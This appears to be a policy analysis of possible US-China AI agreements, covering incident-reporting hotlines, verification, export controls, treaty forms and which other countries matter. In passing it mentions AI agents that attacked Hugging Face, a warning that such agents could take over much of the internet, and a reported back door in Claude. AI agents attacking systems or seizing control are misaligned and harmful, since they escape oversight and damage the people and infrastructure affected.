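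A government can estimate how many incidents another is hiding by checking the other's reports against incidents discovered independently. Suppose the United States reports 40 incidents to China over two years. Victims and journalists independently discover 20 that met the trigger for reporting, and 15 of them are among the 40. The United States seems to report about 75% of its incidents, which suggests a total of about 53, including 13 that it never reported. The real number is probably higher, because an incident that a company works hard to hide is also less likely to reach a journalist.

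A government can fail to report an incident without breaking its promise, because it may not have known about the incident or may have judged in good faith that it fell below the threshold. A domestic reporting law would make these explanations easier to check, because the company's report would be dated. If OpenAI had told a US duty office about the break-in on 13 July and the Chinese government read about it in a newspaper on 30 July, the US government could not plausibly claim to have just found out. The countries could also deposit a hash of each domestic report with a neutral body. In a dispute, the accused government would disclose the relevant reports, and anyone could use the hashes to confirm that the reports had not been changed. A government that wanted to hide an incident might still tell its companies not to write a report.

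## Will the United States, China and other powers agree, and in what form?

A hotline for reporting accidents requires few concessions from the United States or China. Promises to test models, count chips or admit inspectors would require more, and both governments have been fairly open about what they will not give up.

### The American position

On 8 September 2026 Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development "because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Six days later Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needs is a strong and smart president, and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!", as Forlini reported. Yet later that month he agreed with Xi to open an incident channel, and in November he spoke of "joint guardrails".

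These statements are less contradictory than they look. The administration seems willing to accept guardrails that keep AI away from terrorists or that keep people involved in military decisions, but it refuses any that might help Chinese companies overtake American ones.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States also rejects attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Trump complained in Shenzhen about "rogue globalist organizations", though he was referring to the International Criminal Court, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Neither objection rules out a deal with China alone.

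The administration has intervened at home more than its language suggests. The Center for American Progress says American frontier models are subject to a secret licensing system, and that officials used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for weeks. Chinese open-weight models are exempt. Since the US government already holds back its own companies' models for security reasons, it could promise a rival to keep doing so, but it would first have to publish the rules.

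### The Chinese position

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be "secure and controllable" and always under human control. He was there to launch the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress calls Beijing's answer to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains. Since 2023 China has also said it wants governments to discuss AI rules within the United Nations.

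Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster, CCTV, published two conditions for talks. Negotiators would have to separate a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition, and the United States would have to show that any rules also bind its own companies. CCTV suggested that Washington begin by investigating companies such as Anthropic and subjecting them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, since state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from January 2028. That seems generous, because a state law doesn't commit the federal government.

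The two countries may also disagree about what counts as a security threat. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, warned in September that AI in hostile hands could endanger the country's "political, institutional, and ideological security", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The United States could agree with him about hackers but would be unlikely to promise to suppress political criticism.

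China will probably resist any limit that fixes its present position. It already does so with nuclear weapons. As Kang explains in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, it wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it accepts a ceiling. A similar dispute over what is fair could easily arise over chips. If the United States has 16 times China's computing power for training, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a freeze would preserve that ratio. An equal ceiling at twice China's present level would let China double its capacity and require the United States to switch off seven-eighths of its own.

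### Proposals from outside government

Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, suggests starting with misuse by people outside government. The two countries could name kinds of infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Relevant agencies would name emergency contacts, an arrangement that could later become more formal. She criticises Washington for asking for cooperation while expanding sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda, which has let American proposals shape much of the discussion.

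In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models so that safety work could keep up. He argued that AI is increasingly helping to build its successors, and that more capable agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Under his plan, AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators that access.

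According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the plan has four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Level three is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on the Cold War SALT agreements. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody has built a tool to measure how fast AI improves itself. This is a serious gap because even a full log of a data centre's work would not show how much each experiment had sped up the development of the next model.

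Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against model theft and unauthorised distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). In November, he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the United States should coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and added that a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable.

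Chinese officials responded mainly to the part about chips. The Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". Forlini quotes a Hong Kong professor, Babic, who thinks Anthropic is trying to hold on to a vanishing lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from some of what Amodei proposes, though it would also be subject to the evaluators and the speed limit.

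Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself. He said in an interview that it would be a wonderful accomplishment if the United States and China agreed on "some shared standards and testing" (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). *Altman* (The News International, 2026) reports that he had in mind something closer to a shared checklist than a sweeping treaty.

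### Why would the leading country agree?

An equal limit takes more from the country that could otherwise go further, so many Americans see little reason to accept one. As an alternative, they can point to Anthropic's argument that tighter chip controls and action against copying could secure a US lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In Senate testimony, Chhabra (2025), who works for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor Washington can control.

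But a lead does not protect a country from its own accidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, came from an American company. Nor does a lead protect against open-weight models, because criminals can download a Chinese model no matter how far it trails American ones. The United States could therefore benefit from Chinese rules on release, and China from American rules on containment. The Center for American Progress argues that this makes mutual trust unnecessary. In its view, the Chinese Communist Party probably fears an out-of-control American model more than a Chinese one, because chaos could threaten its rule.

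The American lead may also shrink. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) attributes the lead mainly to better access to computing power, which China is determined to match. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) reports that some analysts expect China to overcome its shortage of computing power within two to three years. An American leader who believes this might want to agree on rules early, while China still wants something from the United States. Harding, of the Heritage Foundation in Washington, instead wants to keep the chip controls tight for as long as they work.

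Chip controls make an agreement less urgent for Washington because they offer a way to stay ahead without Beijing's consent. They could also make it safer for American companies to slow down, since a company with a 12-month lead can spend three of those months on safety and still be ahead. Copying American models reduces that lead. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. Both governments may be partly right, because distillation is an ordinary technique but using it on a competitor's service usually breaks the terms of use.

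### Would the country behind cheat?

Anthropic has written that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued during a pause "could inherit the lead". Goldstein quotes this and adds that China's interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American advantage.

The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that treats the problem as a race between two players. The result depends on the gap between the players, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure the players are that there is a prize at all. Both may prefer to pause, both may race, or both may be willing to pause if each can trust the other. In the remaining case, which matches Amodei's fear, the leader pauses and the follower sprints. In the model, this danger ends when the follower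 becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

A much simpler calculation shows why fear of catastrophe matters. Suppose racing gives the follower a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. Racing is worthwhile unless the follower thinks the loss from a catastrophe would exceed 200, since 0.2 × 100 = 0.1 × 200. If the prize is worth 1,000, the loss has to exceed 2,000. The claim that whoever wins AI wins everything is therefore a problem, because leaders who believe it will accept enormous risks. In this version, though, limiting the follower's chips also discourages racing. If having fewer chips halves the follower's chance of winning the original prize, the loss only has to exceed 100, instead of 200, for racing to stop being worthwhile. So the Leuven result seems to depend on how the model treats chips, and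 does not show that export controls are useless.

Distillation is weak evidence that China would break an AI agreement, because the two governments have never agreed to ban it, but American officials might still cite it as proof. The dispute over the 2015 promise on commercial hacking is more relevant. Harding mentions that China has been slow to buy the soybeans it promised in May, but China can't hide a missed purchase, so the delay shows more about its priorities than about whether it would cheat in secret. Chinese officials are suspicious too. According to Xiao, a Chinese government database reported a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using it.

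Export controls limit what a country that cheats on an agreement could achieve with the chips it has. They also make it harder to set up an accurate register of chips, because a Chinese company that declared smuggled chips would have to admit breaking American law. The United States could offer an amnesty for chips declared within a set period, such as 120 days. This would reward smugglers, but inspectors would know where the chips were.

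### Could the talks become a bargaining chip?

Harding notes that Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China, and that in early September a White House review was still holding up a package worth more than $14 billion. Harding wants Trump to keep Taiwan and advanced chips out of any bargain, and warns that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce will not restrain China. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, has also argued for keeping the chip controls, though he sees some value in the current dialogue.

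In December 2025 Trump showed that the export controls are negotiable when he said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that a better offer would get them better chips. In the KPBS report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier AI safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

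Bessent kept export controls out of the September talks, which improves the chances of an agreement. But leaders can still put an agreement on hold over an unrelated dispute. In January 1980, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the SALT II treaty, which he supported, because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan.

Promises that both countries want for their own sake are harder to use as leverage. If China protested against an arms sale by no longer answering the incident line, it would also stop receiving warnings. Larger concessions, such as letting inspectors into data centres, are much more useful as leverage.

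Xiao suggests avoiding new sanctions immediately before a session. This would give each side a reason to schedule sessions to protect itself from sanctions. If officials met every two months and Washington promised no new sanctions for four weeks before each meeting, China would be safe from new sanctions almost half the time.

### What could a government offer in exchange for access?

Inspections expose secrets, so a government that accepts them will want something in return. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and are promised access to civilian nuclear technology. For AI, the obvious equivalent would be access to chips for data centres that are inspected.

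The United States could sell 100,000 chips to a declared Chinese site in ten equal batches, sending each batch only after a successful inspection of the previous one. If inspectors found a breach after the third batch, China would have only 30,000 of the chips. Harding would still object, since he opposes any sale that strengthens China's military and intelligence services.

China might refuse as well. Harding cites a report that the sale of Boeing aircraft agreed in May was collapsing because China did not want to depend on support that the United States could later restrict. Deliveries in batches would make the offer safe for the United States, but they would also create the kind of dependence that China reportedly wanted to avoid.

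The simplest offer is equal access, with Chinese inspectors in Tennessee and American inspectors in Inner Mongolia, but Trump has shown no interest in opening up American AI. As a smaller first step, the Center for American Progress suggests a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in, where Chinese officials could ask questions. Governments could also make it easier for researchers to meet. Xiao says that chances to do so have become scarce and suggests meetings in third countries, where scientists could disagree openly without risking future travel.

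### Treaty, agreement or promise

The table compares the forms an agreement could take, from the American side.

| Form | Who must approve it | How fast it can start | How to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Ten months for New START | After the notice the treaty requires, often three to six months |
| Executive agreement | The president, sometimes with a majority in both houses of Congress | On signature, if Congress need not vote | As the text provides |
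| Political commitment | The president | The same day | At any time |
| Parallel national rules | Whoever makes the rule at home | Days to years | Change the rule |

If all 100 US senators vote, 34 can block a treaty. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but the Communist Party leadership effectively decides. Although this process is easier, China has not ratified the test ban treaty either.

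A treaty does little to stop a later president from leaving it. George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Trump withdrew it from the INF Treaty in 2019, both without a Senate vote. The need to win over 67 senators makes a treaty hard to join, but it has some value because it usually requires support from both parties, and an agreement with that support is less likely to become a target at the next election.

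Executive agreements are legally binding and can take effect very quickly. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents did so on the day it was signed, and a duty to report AI incidents could take the same form. But a 1961 law bars the president from reducing or limiting American armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or with authority from Congress, so a cap on large armed drones would almost certainly need a vote in Congress. That law might not cover a limit on training runs by private companies, but the president would still need legal power to enforce such a limit against them.

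Political commitments are easy to make and to abandon, but they can include strict checks. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a political commitment, gave the IAEA some of the most intrusive access it has ever had. Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, less than three years after negotiators finished the deal, and he could do so without anyone's consent and without breaking a treaty.

Governments can also act in parallel without signing anything. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries removed thousands of weapons from service far faster than a treaty would have allowed. But they had arranged no inspections, and American officials later complained that they could not confirm whether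 Russia had finished.

AI rules already overlap a little by accident. China's draft export controls and California's reporting law both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations. The two governments could keep such thresholds aligned and exchange data on how many models these cover without creating a new institution. But neither would have a right to see the other's evidence, and either could raise its threshold at any time.

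A mixture of forms looks more likely than any single one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects that one to two years of work would produce a flexible set of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. It blames much of the difficulty on an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the officials who understand frontier models are not the ones with power. The Geneva channel did not outlast the Biden administration, which the Asia Society attributes mainly to its staffing by generalist diplomats and security officials.

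The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, already has some of the necessary skill. Since April 2024 it has run classified tests of whether Anthropic's models could help with nuclear and radiological weapons. The Asia Society suggests that the United States and China may find it easier to discuss nuclear, biological and chemical misuse than hacking, because neither country wants others to gain those weapons, while hacking is already a source of bitter dispute.

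### Rules that can change

A treaty that sets a fixed numerical limit could be out of date before it takes effect. New START took effect ten months after it was signed. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would, ten months after signing, allow a model that would have needed about 4.5 × 10^26 operations when the treaty was signed.

Older treaties allow for change by putting technical details in an annex that members can amend without repeating the whole approval process. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that was not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists. Members added these agents through the convention's simplified procedure, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack, which was fairly quick for chemistry. In the same time, AI algorithms improving at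 that rate would become more than 50 times as efficient.

Members of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote that also binds those who voted against. The United States and China would not accept being outvoted on AI. In an agreement between the two, every change would need both countries' approval, so either could block an update by doing nothing.

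The two governments could make the limit tighten by default. The annex might state that the limit falls to a sixth of its value each year unless both governments agree on a different figure. A government that wanted looser rules would then have to persuade the other, because stalling would lead to tighter ones. But the rate of improvement is uncertain. If it were only threefold a year, two years of automatic cuts would leave the limit four times stricter than intended, and the more heavily affected country might withdraw.

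The agreement could also expire after two years unless both sides renew it. This would reassure a government that fears being stuck with a bad rule, and it would give each side a regular chance to demand new concessions. Negotiators could also allow either party to call a meeting within days of a serious incident or a sudden jump in capability. A yearly review is probably enough for definitions, such as what counts as an incident.

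### Which other countries matter?

Membership depends on the promise. The table lists what some other powers control.

| Country | What it controls | Where its absence would matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | More than 5,000 nuclear warheads, and state hackers | Nuclear decisions, cyberattacks |
| Britain | Nuclear weapons, a leading AI testing institute, much of Google DeepMind's staff | Nuclear decisions, shared tests |
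| France | Nuclear weapons, the model developer Mistral, plentiful electricity | Nuclear decisions, rules on publishing weights |
| India | Nuclear weapons, a huge software workforce, growing data centres | Nuclear decisions, later limits on training |
| Israel | Undeclared nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons, chip designers, makers of hacking tools | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks |
| Gulf states | Money, energy and large data centres full of imported chips | Chip registers |

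Russia's agreement matters most on nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and China joined the United States in the similar Lima statement. Russia has joined neither, although it has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Its agreement matters much less for a limit on AI training, because it has few advanced chips and no leading model.

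The Gulf states, by contrast, have no nuclear weapons, but the United Arab Emirates plans a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. A Chinese or American company could rent chips there for work that an agreement banned at home. Washington could try to prevent this by attaching conditions to the American export licences that the chips need. Beijing would want to know that the same conditions applied to American tenants.

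A register that tracks chips from the factory onward needs Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea to take part. TSMC in Taiwan dominates chip manufacturing, ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and two South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory. An agreement to share incident warnings doesn't require these countries to join.

### Shenzhen, Paris and New York

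In November 2026 leaders tried three groupings. The smallest met in Shenzhen on the 19th, when Trump, Xi and Putin talked for a little over an hour. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their four-point declaration. The three promised to work for reform of the United Nations, planned to produce more refined petroleum, and objected to abuse of jurisdiction by the International Criminal Court. They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The White House released the text as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

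None of the points concerns AI, and the leaders set no date for the nuclear dialogue. Xi separately proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism among the three countries, according to Kang. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reported that analysts thought the summit was unlikely to change the main disputes over AI. The nuclear dialogue would still be the natural place to ask Putin to repeat the Lima sentence. Doing so would take only a few minutes, but it would not solve any of the problems of verifying the commitment.

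Ten days earlier, six governments, including those of France and Canada, had backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, The Next Web reported that month. Ten companies signed too, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", which leaves each signer to decide when to be tested. They accepted no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Company signatures are useful because engineers notice an incident before any ministry does. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join.

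On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all countries to work out a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. The General Assembly made a start in 2025 by creating a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on AI, but neither can inspect anything. The Trump administration objects most firmly to independent oversight. China favours UN talks in principle but has not offered to let a UN body into its laboratories.

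### Starting with two or with many

Two countries can reach agreement faster than a large group can. If each country independently has a 90% chance of accepting a text, two will both accept it 81% of the time, ten will all accept it 35% of the time, and twenty will all accept it 12% of the time. Real governments influence each other, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but they help explain why large bodies that need consensus tend to produce vague texts. Most of the leading models are also American or Chinese, so an agreement that left out either country would have limited value.

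The weakness of a deal between only the United States and China is that it leaves out other countries. Their governments may resent rules made without them, and their developers could publish the kind of model weights that American and Chinese companies hold back.

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water combined the two approaches. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in under two weeks, and their governments opened it to all countries. More than 100 signed within months. France and China refused, and both tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. The treaty still prevented most of the fallout, because the countries that had done most of the atmospheric testing stopped those tests.

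An AI agreement could grow in the same way, but one determined outsider might do more damage. A single developer outside the agreement can release a dangerous model for anyone to download, whereas a French nuclear test in the Pacific did not give anyone else a bomb. Members could press outsiders to join by selling advanced chips only to countries that accept the rules. The Montreal Protocol used a similar restriction on trade with non-members, and every country eventually joined. The United States and its allies would enforce the chip restriction, and China would have to help run a system much like the export controls it now condemns.
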